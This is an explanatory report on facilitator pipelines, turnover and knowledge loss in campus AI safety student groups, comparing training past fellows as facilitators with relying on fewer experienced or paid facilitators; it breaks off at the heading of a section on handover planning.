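# Facilitator pipelines, turnover and knowledge loss in campus AI safety groups

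## How campus AI safety groups work and why they keep losing people

Campus AI safety groups are student organizations that teach other students about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help some of them start careers reducing those risks. These careers include technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and policy work on how governments and companies should control them. The groups host speakers, socials, reading groups and research projects, but students usually join through an introductory fellowship, a discussion course of six to ten weekly meetings led by other students, called facilitators. Facilitators seldom stay long because they graduate, go abroad for a term, take jobs or lose interest, so the group has to find and train replacements almost every term.

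Most of the groups are young. Their number grew within a few years from nearly zero to about 70 worldwide in 2024. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) reports groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors such groups, supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. Its support programme has since grown to more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 in its early rounds, according to Kairos (2026). Kairos's figures exclude groups it doesn't support, so the true spread is wider.

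### Inside an introductory fellowship

The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MAIA, runs a typical fellowship. MAIA's *Get Involved* lists an application deadline of September 23 for autumn 2026 and eight weekly meetings starting the week of September 28. Fellows meet over dinner in the group's office, in sections of about ten with two facilitators. They discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend (misalignment), how this could cause harm, technical remedies, policy, and careers in the field.

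*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes meetings at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2024–25 where six to eight people got a free dinner, read in silence for about an hour and then discussed the reading for another hour, with no homework. Georgia Tech's fellowship that year also used groups of six to eight, which met for ninety minutes a week over six weeks. Its organizers Yixiong and Parv say in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that they distilled the syllabus from a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organization that grew out of the 2021 rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals. Georgia Tech's *AI Safety Fellowship* listing includes the question of how to specify human values in an objective function, meaning how to write down what people care about as a quantity a machine can maximize.

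Fellows meet each week in small groups called cohorts, each with a facilitator who leads the discussion. Facilitators keep the conversation going, explain what the readings leave unclear and notice when someone stops coming. Preparation can be light if the group already has a syllabus, but it takes longer without one. The facilitators of UBC's policy reading group, who picked new readings every week, spent two to four hours on each session.

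An organizer runs the group itself. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an account by a student who led Oxford's group for a year, describes routine work such as posters, rooms, attendance lists, emails and correspondence with the university. Nobody was enthusiastic about these jobs, so they often fell to the leader. The hours can be long. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, the founder of a group at George Washington University estimates spending about 15 hours a week on it in spring 2026, more than on any single class, and says the other organizers spent about five hours each.

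Many people both facilitate and organize. Josh co-founded the UBC group and also led a cohort. When someone like him graduates, the group loses both a facilitator and an organizer. Few facilitators or organizers are paid. Under the terms Kairos announced in July 2025, its money covers meals, rooms and similar expenses, and only select graduate students may receive a stipend for their time. Yixiong and Parv think a stipend for facilitators is worth the cost.

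The entry requirements are also low. According to Topaz, Kairos asks organizers in its support programme to know enough to explain the core concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Those who mentor other organizers typically need only one year of organizing experience.

### One student's calendar

The academic calendar explains much of this. MAIA's eight meetings run from the end of September to the week of November 16, which is most of the teaching semester. Someone who finishes the fellowship in November cannot lead a cohort until the spring round, and each later step up tends to take another semester.

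If everything goes to plan, a student who joins at the start of a four-year American degree is a fellow in her first autumn and leads a cohort that spring. In her second year she facilitates again and starts to help with organizing. She runs the group in her third year. In her fourth she advises her successor, a custom at Yale's effective altruism group, and then graduates. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good; many AI safety groups split off from its student groups.) The group gets three semesters of facilitating and two of leadership from her.

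Students who start later or go away for a semester have much less time. The table assumes two semesters a year and an autumn fellowship.

| When the student takes the fellowship | Semesters left before graduation | After one semester away | If the final year also goes to advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of a four-year degree | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Second year | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Third year | 3 | 2 | 0 |
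| First year of a two-year master's | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The case in the bottom row is not rare. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that the group accepted about 126 people to its technical fellowship across the two semesters of 2025–26: 56 undergraduates, 40 master's students, 15 doctoral students and 15 people who were not students. A year earlier, Yixiong and Parv had recommended recruiting both first-years and graduate students. First-years can help organize for a few more years, while graduate students are better qualified and more reliable. Master's students, at least, know more when they arrive but leave sooner.

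Some founders start their groups shortly before they graduate. Lucy and Josh founded theirs in their final undergraduate year, and Chin did the same at the University of Virginia. The George Washington founder began in the last semester before graduating, spent about a month of it on publicity and recruitment, and later regretted not having started in the first or second year. Students can take on leadership earlier, as at Georgia Tech, an older group that named a second-year student as one of its co-directors in April 2026.

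Learning the subject also takes time. By the time students in effective altruism groups know the ideas well enough to lead, they have little time left to do so, according to Antonio's *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, which drew on interviews with organizers. This is probably at least as true of AI safety groups, where a leader may also have to follow technical research.

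### Where people drop out

The best-known turnover figure comes from *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, a post for effective altruism groups, which puts the loss at roughly 25% of all potential members every year. This figure seems to be calculated from the length of a four-year degree rather than measured. On a campus with four equal classes, a quarter of the students graduate each year, so after two years half of the people a group could once have recruited are gone.

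The estimate is for potential members, and the rate is probably higher for organizers because they tend to be older. A team drawn equally from the second, third and fourth years loses a third of its people at graduation, and one drawn equally from the top two years loses half. George Washington's group had about six organizers in spring 2026, and three of them left the university at the end of the semester.

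Graduation is the most predictable reason people leave, but fellows also drop out during the course. In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and its policy cohorts at about 85%. Khire and colleagues now suggest starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people so that it ends with five or six, a good number for discussion. When fellows drop out, the group also has fewer candidates to lead later cohorts.

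Groups lose more people between terms. UBC accepted 32 fellows in its first term, but only one wanted to facilitate in the second. *My working model of EA attrition* describes an effective altruism group at Queen's University in Canada that fell from about 17 active members in the autumn to about 10 in the winter, though its organizers put at least as much work into the second term. Part of the drop came from members moving into organizing roles.

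Applications also fall after the new year. They dropped from 58 to 26 for UBC's technical course, from 150 to 88 for Georgia Tech's technical fellowship, and from 94 to 27 for its policy fellowship. Georgia Tech, which had run out of capacity in the autumn, still took more technical fellows in the spring (68, up from about 58). But a group without surplus applicants will have fewer spring graduates who could facilitate the busy autumn round.

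Most student groups go dormant in the summer. A fellow who finished in April may hear nothing until September, and by then has new classes and other clubs to choose from. MAIA runs an online fellowship over the summer, in sections of about six with one facilitator each.

Groups lose people in the middle of the year to exchanges and outside programmes. Lucy spent UBC's second term at a full-time AI safety fellowship in London. The rest of the team took over her duties, with one person in charge of each programme. The founders say this worked because most of the team members were organized and needed little oversight. Exchanges can also take leaders away when they would be most useful. Antonio gives the example of a university where students commonly go on exchange in the spring of their third year, when a leader would often have both the experience and the time to contribute most.

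Some people leave because the group has succeeded. Chin and Rodskog say it is not uncommon for the strongest students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in the field within 6 to 12 months, and Kairos reports that more people are dropping out of university to do this work. Antonio allows that such a move may well do more good than another year of organizing, but it still leaves a cohort without a facilitator. These departures also mean that the semester counts in the table are upper limits.

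### Hands, know-how and understanding

A departing student can leave three different gaps, and filling one does little to fill the others, although organizers often talk about turnover as one problem.

The most visible shortage is of people free to lead a cohort on a given evening. The UBC group had no facilitators for an introductory course on AI governance, so it ran a drop-in policy reading group instead, which averaged about five people a session. Its founders recommend a higher-commitment program for any group that can staff one. A shortage of facilitators is easy to count and can be quick to fix, since a capable fellow from one semester can lead a cohort in the next.

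Groups also lose knowledge of how to run the programme, which is hard to notice until it is gone. After a year, the UBC founders had learned that department newsletters brought in more applicants than any other form of publicity, and that official club status, which they had declined, would have made rooms much easier to book. Georgia Tech's organizers learned to settle speakers and logistics about six weeks ahead. Departing organizers can record facts like these in a transition document, which explains a job to the next person who holds it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* makes the same distinction, treating a retreat checklist as worth leaving behind and some experience as not worth trying to explain. Leaders also get little practice at annual jobs such as the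 autumn club fair, which someone with a one-year term does only once.

Understanding AI safety is a separate matter from running a group. Khire and colleagues distinguish "high-context" organizers, who know the field well, from "low-context" ones, who are still learning it. They want newcomers to manage the finance spreadsheets and process applications so that the research and policy leads can spend their time on promising members. This division only makes sense if a person can be good at running a programme before knowing much about its subject. The group at George Washington University had the reverse problem, which more volunteers would not have fixed. It had money, speakers and a willing team, but its founder, a policy specialist, felt out of depth teaching technical material and doubted that most members could explain what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind today's language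 models) by the end of the semester.

Senior leaders' lack of time and junior leaders' lack of skill can also make each other worse. Jeremy Kintana, a former director of the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says it is in a "constant state of churn". In *WAISI needs a smoother journey from "new" to "experienced"*, he writes that its senior leaders lack time and its junior leaders lack competence. When the seniors hand down small tasks and supervise them closely, they lose time and the juniors learn little. Such a group can have plenty of people but few with both the time and the skill to lead.

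Antonio distinguishes succession, which is finding and choosing the next person for a role, from handover, which is passing on the work, contacts and knowledge once that person is chosen. Antonio also reports that quality tends to drop, perhaps temporarily, when new leaders take over an effective altruism group, and attributes this to missing experience, logistical hiccups and changes of strategy. The distinction is helpful because a group can choose an excellent successor and still have these problems.

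Organizers have four main responses to these losses. One is to train past participants as facilitators every term, so that each round of the fellowship supplies facilitators for the next. Another is to rely on fewer, more experienced facilitators because they understand the field better, even if that means running fewer cohorts. A third is for leaders to start looking for successors at least a year before they leave, and to work alongside them for part of that time. The fourth is to run fewer activities, so that the remaining students can do the work well without burning out.

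## The case for training past participants as facilitators

When an introductory fellowship ends, the group has several people who have just read the whole syllabus, watched someone lead a cohort every week and seen which sessions went poorly. Few other students on campus have that preparation. If some of these participants lead cohorts the next term, and some of their fellows do the same a term later, the group can replace facilitators who leave for as long as it keeps running fellowships.

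A group can staff its cohorts with past participants even if only a few of them volunteer. Suppose each cohort has one facilitator and ends with n fellows, a share c of those fellows agree to lead a cohort next term, and a share r of the current facilitators return. For every facilitator it has now, the group will have r + cn next term, so it holds steady when c = (1 − r)/n. If five fellows finish each cohort, one in five has to volunteer when no facilitator returns, and one in ten when half return. To double the number of cohorts when half the facilitators return, three in ten have to volunteer. Dropout makes this much harder. If each cohort shrinks to two fellows and no facilitator returns, one of the two has to volunteer. The UBC group that Lucy and Josh founded, where one of 32 accepted fellows volunteered, fell below all of these rates.

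### A next step for alumni

Facilitating also gives alumni a reason to stay, which groups have struggled to provide in other ways. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative says that fellows who don't join its team have no "obvious next thing" to do. Most are not yet ready for competitive research programmes such as MATS, which pairs participants with AI safety researchers, and few of the university's professors work on the subject. The organizers tried suggesting projects, forming teams and mentoring the teams themselves. They expect two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both are far behind schedule. They also asked fellows to choose possible mentors from another research programme and try a one- or two-week sprint, but nobody went on to pursue a project independently. Of the roughly 40 people who joined the group's self-study cohorts in machine learning, two still work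 with the group.

The UBC group had similar trouble. Nobody completed the optional project it offered during reading break, and two people came to a small hackathon before final exams. Lucy and Josh partly blame the timing and the lack of mentors.

Leading a cohort avoids several of these obstacles. It requires no research mentor or place on an outside programme, and it has a fixed weekly slot and an end date. It is also harder to neglect. Georgia Tech's organizers found that students readily agreed to do research and then slacked off, whereas a facilitator who misses a session leaves half a dozen participants waiting.

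Facilitators will probably learn something too. The organizer of a fellowship in Christchurch, New Zealand, who taught about nine people a week, writes in *I made an AI safety fellowship* of having "learnt so much from teaching". According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, most facilitators learn a lot even though they already know the subject, but the page is meant to recruit facilitators and may overstate the benefit. Some alumni can later find paid work as facilitators. AI Safety, Ethics and Society, an online course from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, counted involvement in student groups as relevant background for its 2025–26 facilitators and paid them $1,500 each for leading one course group.

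The chance to facilitate may especially appeal to graduate students, whom groups find hard to attract. *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the views of organizers from 13 groups, reports a suggestion that the best way to engage graduate students is to have them lead something, such as a fellowship or a reading group.

Georgia Tech's organizers are not sure that every fellow needs a next step, and suggest that the lack of one may usefully select for people who find their own way into the field. That is reasonable if the aim is to find future researchers, but a group that also needs facilitators next term can't wait to see which fellows return.

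### The 2021 rounds

The practice dates back to the first version of the course that many groups still adapt. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, talked with an organizer at EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in England, about the city's AI safety discussion group. People read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Beginners with no background tended to drift away, and those who knew the field learned little from the discussion. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.)

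EA Cambridge began by asking leaders of AI safety groups around the world to test the curriculum and prepare to facilitate later rounds, and ten signed up. From January to March 2021, Ngo led a cohort of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, led a second cohort of five.

The organizer expected about 50 people to apply for the summer round, few enough for ten facilitators to teach in groups of five. More than 250 applied. EA Cambridge accepted 168 and found 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts. The first round had only ten leaders, so at least 18 of the 28 facilitators had not led a cohort in that round.

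The summer facilitators got fairly light training. EA Cambridge offered them a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and role-played leading a difficult discussion. A written guide gave general advice, and tips and prompts for each week's session. EA Cambridge also ranked participants and facilitators by its estimate of their AI safety knowledge, machine-learning skill and career stage, and grouped people of similar rank. This made it less likely that a junior facilitator would lead a cohort of researchers.

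Some cohorts thrived and a few dwindled to nothing. For the next round, the organizer wanted to vet and train facilitators better and improve how cohorts were matched. Another idea was to name backup facilitators, who would agree in advance to step in if someone else became less available. Campus groups could easily copy this, because an alum who can't promise eight weeks may be able to cover two.

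The 2021 example only partly supports today's practice. The ten leaders already ran AI safety groups and learned the material from specialists, while a campus alum may have first encountered the subject three months earlier, in a cohort led by another student. The programme also began asking for more experience. For the early 2022 round, EA Cambridge sought facilitators who already had a broad background in machine learning and AI safety, or in AI governance. It offered them an optional £800 and still expected a shortage. AI Safety Fundamentals later required facilitators to have worked in a relevant area, such as machine-learning research or public policy.

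### Georgia Tech's route from fellow to organizer

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has a more developed method of turning fellows into staff, but nearly all of it is for organizers. The table combines the advice Yixiong and Parv gave after 2024–25 with the practice the group described a year later.

| Step | What the group does | Role it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit early | Draws first-years into the fellowship, especially at the year's first club fair | Organizer |
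| Spot promising fellows | Looks for achievement in their own field, clear thinking, willingness to revise plans and reliability | Organizer or researcher |
| Talk one to one | Leaders hold about four conversations a week with new people | Organizer or researcher |
| Invite | Sends promising graduates of the fellowship a call for organizers each semester | Organizer |
| Try out | Gives candidates a two-week work trial | Organizer |
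| Pair up | A newcomer meets an experienced organizer for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two | Organizer |
| Choose facilitators | Looks for knowledge of AI safety and an affable manner | Facilitator |

The early steps depend on personal contact. Georgia Tech's organizers advise telling promising people directly that they would make good organizers, because raising someone's ambitions is "often a self-fulfilling prophecy". Parv joined this way, after he and Yixiong had dinner and Yixiong brought him onto the team over the following week. Parv has since become chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the group has also had to replace him.

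After being invited, candidates do two weeks of operational work as a trial, and the group keeps those who meet its standard. The organizers watch how quickly people respond and finish tasks, how conscientious they are, whether they work well with the team and whether they put in substantial hours. They say that applications and interviews reveal little of this. New members then join a "big-little system", meeting regularly and briefly with an experienced organizer.

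Recruiting first-years takes longer to benefit a group. Yixiong and Parv recommended it, but in the same post they planned to advertise less to undergraduates and put more effort into graduate students, because powerful AI might arrive before a first-year had the skills to help. Even so, undergraduates took 38 of the 68 places in the technical fellowship in spring 2026. A group that expects powerful AI soon has less reason to wait for first-years to develop those skills, but it still needs someone to run it in two years.

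None of these steps tests whether a person can lead a discussion, and a candidate who answers every email promptly may still talk over a shy fellow. A group could adapt the trial for facilitators by asking a fellow to lead 20 minutes of one of the later sessions while the current facilitator watches and gives feedback. It could adapt the pairing by giving each new facilitator an experienced one to call after each of the first few meetings.

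### How to train a facilitator

Groups no longer have to write their own training. In *Running versions of our courses*, BlueDot Impact lets student societies use its facilitator course, including the exercises and session plans, but says it can't run the training for them. A group therefore needs at least one person who can lead the training.

According to AI Safety Fundamentals, the training takes two weeks. Each week, new facilitators study for two hours on their own and then join a two-hour group discussion led by BlueDot's staff. One unit, BlueDot Impact's *Facilitating Sessions*, assigns 45 minutes of material, including a facilitator's handbook and a resource on questioning techniques for teachers. Optional reading covers challenging behaviour in a group.

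Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two Australian academics who helped BlueDot revise its training in early 2023, describe the method more fully in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*. They adapted it for effective altruism organizers in Australia and New Zealand. Participants prepared for one to two hours a week and then attended a two-hour online workshop. In the first week they worked out what they valued in a facilitator, as distinct from a teacher, and practised leading a group. In one exercise, a participant led a discussion of about 15 minutes on common ways that facilitation fails, and then everyone spent a few minutes writing feedback. In a longer exercise, one person led the group in criticizing an existing learning activity, and then another led them in redesigning it.

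The course taught a cycle called APPLES: ask a question, pause, pick someone to answer, listen, elaborate on the answer and summarize. In an AI safety cohort, a facilitator might ask why a company would release a model it had doubts about, wait ten seconds and then call on someone who hasn't spoken. Saeri and Noetel loosened the cycle and told facilitators to keep asking themselves what the group's purpose was at that moment.

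Nine people completed the survey before the course, and seven completed the survey after it. Their average confidence rose by half a point on a five-point scale, with the largest gain in managing participants and the smallest in asking questions. Most were not beginners, and the surveys recorded how they felt about their own skills, not how much their groups learned. Saeri and Noetel also doubt that the course would scale easily, because some participants most valued how the two of them had made it safe to fail. A student running the same session plans for the first time may not be able to create that safety.

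A simpler session could fit into one evening. *Group discussion facilitator training guide* describes training for about 100 facilitators of online effective altruism courses. It gives written tips, such as asking each person in turn when a group is quiet, or asking for reasons to disagree when everyone agrees. But its author thought people have to practise handling a live discussion. For half of the main session, facilitators took turns leading small groups while the others played difficult participants. Rounds began as five minutes of discussion and three of feedback, then changed to four of each after people asked for more feedback. Of the 82 people who said what they found most valuable, 80 chose the role-play. Several also asked for a written guide when they already had one, so groups that plan to train facilitators by sending them a document should expect that some may overlook it.

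Some groups share the work of training and finding facilitators. AI Safety Collab, which runs one course across many local groups, offered facilitator training in 2025 and pooled facilitators so that a group with too few could borrow from another. This helps new groups most, since they have no alumni to draw on. AI Safety Collab also reduced each volunteer's workload in its winter 2026 round by shortening the course from eight weeks to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion.

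New facilitators can also learn beside an experienced one. MAIA pairs its facilitators, which would make this easy, although the group describes them as top members with experience in AI safety research and doesn't mention trainees. Its alumni reach that point gradually, and can apply for membership after the fellowship. The application takes about an hour, and the executive board reviews it. A group that wanted a formal apprenticeship could have an alum co-lead for one term, gradually taking on more of each session, and lead alone the next. This takes two people per cohort, so a group with few facilitators might have to run fewer cohorts in the first term.

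### Teaching what one has only just learned

The main worry is that recent participants will teach material they barely understand, since they may have read each text only once. Many who finished the summer 2021 course said they were still confused about two basic ideas, inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what its developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the trained system pursues that objective and not another goal that happened to score well in training. If one of those participants led the session on this distinction a few months later, their fellows could easily leave with the same confusion, and some of those fellows would lead the next round.

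Supporters reply that a facilitator's job is to get people to think questions through, not to lecture. The readings supply the content and a session plan supplies the questions. BlueDot Impact's training fits this view, since it concentrates on facilitation rather than AI safety knowledge. Preparation can also make up for some inexperience. A facilitator's guide published by BlueDot recommends writing out answers to every exercise before the session, because having a worked answer makes it easier to challenge a participant's. A facilitator who can't answer a question can look it up and report back the next week.

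Justice, a doctoral student who led the more advanced machine learning programme at UBC, thought facilitators didn't need to be active researchers. He told Lucy and Josh that anyone who had completed the exercises and knew the software well should be able to facilitate, though his own background had helped him a lot in answering questions and giving context.

The realistic alternative to a new facilitator is often no cohort at all. The student group NUAIS told applicants to its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* that a shortage of experienced facilitators kept it from accepting more people. It again called experienced facilitators a "real bottleneck" for its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*. For someone the group would otherwise turn away, a cohort led by a well-prepared alum with a good session plan is probably better than no cohort.

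The claim that facilitators need little subject knowledge is weaker. BlueDot could concentrate on discussion skills because it had selected people who already knew the field. Saeri and Noetel describe its facilitators as content experts who needed help with teaching, whereas campus alumni are likely to need help with both. Georgia Tech's fellows also told Yixiong and Parv that the two most useful traits in a facilitator were people skills and knowledge of AI safety, so training alumni only to run a good discussion would leave out the second.

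Most alumni can lead a discussion of why people worry about AI, but fewer can correct a wrong account of how a training method works. Georgia Tech is moving its curriculum away from technical papers and towards strategy and the reasons for concern, which should make it easier for alumni to teach. Oxford's group, OAISI, split its early 2025 fellowship into three weeks of fundamentals followed by three weeks on either a technical or a governance track. A group running a course like that could have recent alumni teach the first half and save its few experienced people for the second.

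## The case for fewer and more experienced facilitators

Other organizers think a group should open only as many cohorts as it has people it trusts to lead a discussion of AI safety research. Applicants without a place could wait a term or study elsewhere. Alumni who have never done research would not lead cohorts, even if they wanted to.

In the guide to its introductory fellowship, HAIST, the Harvard AI Safety Team, quotes a guess that groups should have "fewer sections facilitated by a more elite group of facilitators" than they would by default. The person who made the guess admits they don't know how much value better facilitators add. HAIST cares about facilitator quality because it aims the fellowship at highly talented technical students. When the guide was written, HAIST had only used facilitators with AI safety research experience, which it calls a luxury that comes from having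 many involved members.

Students like these may ask why a method failed, or whether an old result holds for newer models, and the week's reading often doesn't answer these questions. A researcher is more likely to have an answer, and may also know who is looking for collaborators. A strong student who finds the discussion shallow at their first session may not come back.

### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

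HAIST's standard dates from a semester of very fast growth. Over three months in autumn 2022, a group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read papers grew into two large organizations, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). More than 230 people applied to their introductory fellowship. About 130 enrolled, in 13 cohorts, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote up the semester.

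Everyone who led an introductory cohort, except one of the organizers, was a doctoral student or worked full-time on AI safety. The groups also ran reading groups on policy and on the science of deep learning. Across all of these, every facilitator but one had done research on their group's topic. The organizers had confirmed most of the facilitators over the summer, and think this is partly why they found such good people. HAIST's later guide schedules facilitator recruitment from two weeks before the semester to its second week, when many doctoral students probably already have other commitments.

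The organizers believed that experienced facilitators taught better, led better discussions and made the programme look credible and professional. Credibility mattered because they had advertised by writing to advanced computer science and mathematics classes and presenting AI safety mainly as a set of interesting technical problems. Students who came for those problems would expect their facilitator to understand them.

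The fellows' preferences partly support this argument. Many named recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as their favourite part of the course. It is also some of the hardest material for a recent participant to teach. The organizers regretted leaving this material until weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out.

Knowing the literature also helped the organizers improve the course while it was running. Some cohorts met early in the week, and if a reading went badly there, the organizers tried to find a clearer text on the same topic before the later cohorts met. A student who has read only the syllabus would struggle to find a replacement in two days. The organizers also sometimes gave different cohorts different readings and compared the results.

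The organizers had no beginner-led cohorts for comparison, so their view of the facilitators is a judgment about their own successful semester. They also had a new office, free food and two retreats, any of which could have improved the fellowship.

The organizers openly acknowledged that their approach had drawbacks for existing members. Most full members were too busy for the research programme, which paired 20 students with mentors, and few met the high standard for facilitating, so they were left with a weekly meeting and the retreats. The organizers concluded that they had put slightly too much work into the introductory fellowship and too little into activities for people who already knew the basics. The high standard also meant that these members got no practice leading a cohort, so the groups had to look for researchers again the next time.

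### Paying facilitators

Few campuses have as many AI safety researchers as Harvard and MIT, and those who are nearby usually have other work. Money is the most direct way to attract them. Yixiong and Parv recommend stipends as a way to get qualified people. OAISI paid all its facilitators by the hour in early 2025 and gave them the option of signing up for just half of the six-week course, so a governance specialist could teach only the three weeks on governance. EA Cambridge offered facilitators £800 for its early 2022 round so that people with the right knowledge could afford to take part, and it let them donate or decline the money.

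BlueDot Impact, which took over that course, publishes its rates in more detail. The older terms come from AI Safety Fundamentals, the 2024 terms from BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, and the current terms from its *Facilitate our courses*.

| Terms | Pay | Work |
|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, early 2022 | £800, optional | One round |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | £1,180 for one group | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks, including training |
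| BlueDot's Teaching Fellows, 2024 | £4,900 to £9,600 a round | 5 to 10 cohorts, at 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks |
| BlueDot, current rates | $250 a session, and $150 for each extra group | About 5 hours a session for the first group |

An eight-week campus cohort would cost $2,000 at BlueDot Impact's current rate. Georgia Tech's 16 six-week cohorts in 2024–25 would have cost $24,000 with a different facilitator for each. Most student groups would need outside money. BlueDot invites people who run its courses locally to apply for grants, which can cover a stipend. Pathfinder, the Kairos programme for organizers, offers stipends only to graduate students.

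Pay can also attract the wrong people. BlueDot discourages applicants who see the job as "low-effort passive income", and a student group that offers $50 an hour should probably expect a few applicants with that attitude.

### Taking over the chores

Groups can also take up less of a facilitator's time. At Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, organizers booked the rooms, brought the food, printed the readings and followed up with the keenest participants, so a researcher could just turn up and lead the discussion. This relied on more than a dozen organizers, who each spent over ten hours a week on the fellowship, the office, the retreats and other programmes. They knew that smaller groups couldn't match this, and stressed how much it had helped to make one or two programmes great before adding more.

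At OAISI, by contrast, facilitators had to arrange meeting times, answer questions on Slack between sessions, and supply the printed readings and snacks. They were paid for their hours, but a group that is short of experts could easily hand the printing and snacks to someone else, such as an alum who isn't ready to lead but could sit in on the discussion.

Preparation takes more time than any of these chores. BlueDot allows three hours of preparation for each two-hour session. Harvard and MIT's fellows did all their reading during the meeting, so facilitators could reread the text alongside them. Ready-made session plans would save more time, and so would asking one person to lead two cohorts in the same week. BlueDot pays $150 for an extra group, which implies about three hours' work at its usual hourly rate. One facilitator would therefore spend about eight hours a week on two cohorts,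 compared with a total of ten for two facilitators.

### Why BlueDot gave each facilitator more cohorts

In 2024, BlueDot created the role of Teaching Fellow, a part-time or full-time facilitator who leads five to ten cohorts, helps improve the curriculum and offers participants one-to-one calls. Before that, its facilitators had typically led one or two cohorts each. In 2022, the course's organizers had struggled to find enough good facilitators and ended up sending last-minute messages to people they knew.

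BlueDot Impact's reasons were that facilitators with several cohorts tended to teach better, help their participants more after the course, and give more nuanced feedback on the curriculum. It published no figures for this, and the pattern may partly exist because good facilitators are more likely to take on a second cohort. But repetition probably helps too. Someone who leads the same session five times in a week can fix a confusing question before the next group meets, while a campus facilitator with one cohort has to wait until next term.

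Teaching Fellows don't seem to have earned more per cohort than other facilitators. The bottom and top of their pay range are within £40 of what AI Safety Fundamentals listed for anyone leading five or ten groups. The attraction was more likely steady work, since BlueDot hoped to run its courses back to back and keep good facilitators all year.

BlueDot has also raised its requirements for facilitators. AI Safety Fundamentals had accepted people from related areas such as ordinary machine-learning research. BlueDot now wants knowledge that goes well beyond the curriculum and turns down people with no direct experience in the field. It counts governance work and field-building as well as research, so an experienced student organizer might qualify. It also expects facilitators to spot talent, and pays them $50 for each mentoring call with a standout participant, up to four per group. Each cohort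 of *Frontier AI Governance*, BlueDot's free 40-hour course, has a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance.

BlueDot doesn't hold campus groups to this standard. Anyone may run an independent version of its courses without permission (BlueDot Impact, 2026). BlueDot selects facilitators only for its official cohorts, where it also pays them.

These official courses weaken the argument that, without alumni facilitators, some applicants would get no cohort at all. A group that turns people away can send them to a free online course with a specialist facilitator. But BlueDot doesn't accept everyone, and an online cohort won't introduce a student to others on the same campus.

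### MIT and Northwestern

MAIA still assigns two facilitators with research experience to each cohort of about ten. Because such facilitators are scarce, this limits how many fellows a group can take. With six qualified facilitators, a group can run three cohorts in pairs, for about 30 fellows, or six cohorts with one facilitator each, for about 60. But a pair can cover for each other if one is ill, and one can notice who has gone quiet while the other is talking.

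MAIA can find enough such people partly because membership is also open to independent researchers and students from Boston-area universities other than MIT. Members get a 24-hour office, computing power for their research and small-group conversations with visiting researchers. These benefits give researchers reasons to stay involved other than teaching beginners.

Northwestern's group, NUAIS, had a much smaller pool, and a shortage of experienced facilitators limited its intake. Its page for the *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* lists two facilitators and invites anyone comfortable with the syllabus to get in touch about facilitating. That requirement is far lower than Harvard's, and NUAIS was still short of facilitators. If it had required research experience, it might have had to cancel the fellowship.

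Groups without local researchers could look for facilitators online, as BlueDot does. But Georgia Tech constantly struggled with attendance at its virtual technical study groups, and planned to hold them in person with food.

### The research that facilitators give up

The people who meet this standard could be doing AI safety research instead. Justice, the doctoral student who led UBC's technical programme, told Lucy and Josh that AI safety researchers should generally do research rather than facilitate, unless they could spend a Saturday facilitating without getting less research done the following week. He thought this was possible because facilitators help with problems without having to solve them, which makes facilitating less tiring than participating.

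His own choice was easier than this advice suggests. He had applied for a grant to do AI safety research, his ideal alternative, and didn't get it. His remaining option was to work as a teaching assistant on a university course. The UBC programme took less time, which left him more hours for research, and it let him review practical fundamentals. It met for four hours on Thursday evenings for seven weeks. The students were tired by then from the week's lectures, and Justice thought eight hours on a weekend day would have worked better for them, though it would have doubled the facilitator's hours in the room.

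At BlueDot's five hours a session, a full-time researcher who facilitates an eight-week cohort gives up 40 hours, or about one working week each term. That could be worthwhile if even one of the ten fellows does good work in the field as a result, but this is hard to predict. Lucy and Josh concluded that running a university group is not the most efficient use of an experienced AI safety researcher's time.

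Even groups that value experience may prefer to use it outside the weekly discussion. Georgia Tech's group was short of research mentors, so it had its experienced organizers manage student projects. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* also recommends that they spend a lot of their time on the most promising fellows. A doctoral student with five free hours a week could lead one cohort or have five long conversations with those fellows.

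Relying on graduate students doesn't end turnover either. Many master's students leave within two years. Doctoral students usually stay longer, but they also take internships, write their theses and graduate, and their research experience makes them attractive to employers in the field. MAIA's members and alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Georgia Tech's group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. Suppose a group has five doctoral students, each leading ten fellows, and two leave. If none of its alumni has led a cohort, the group has to find two more researchers before the next term or take 20 fewer fellows.

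## The case for planning the handover a year ahead

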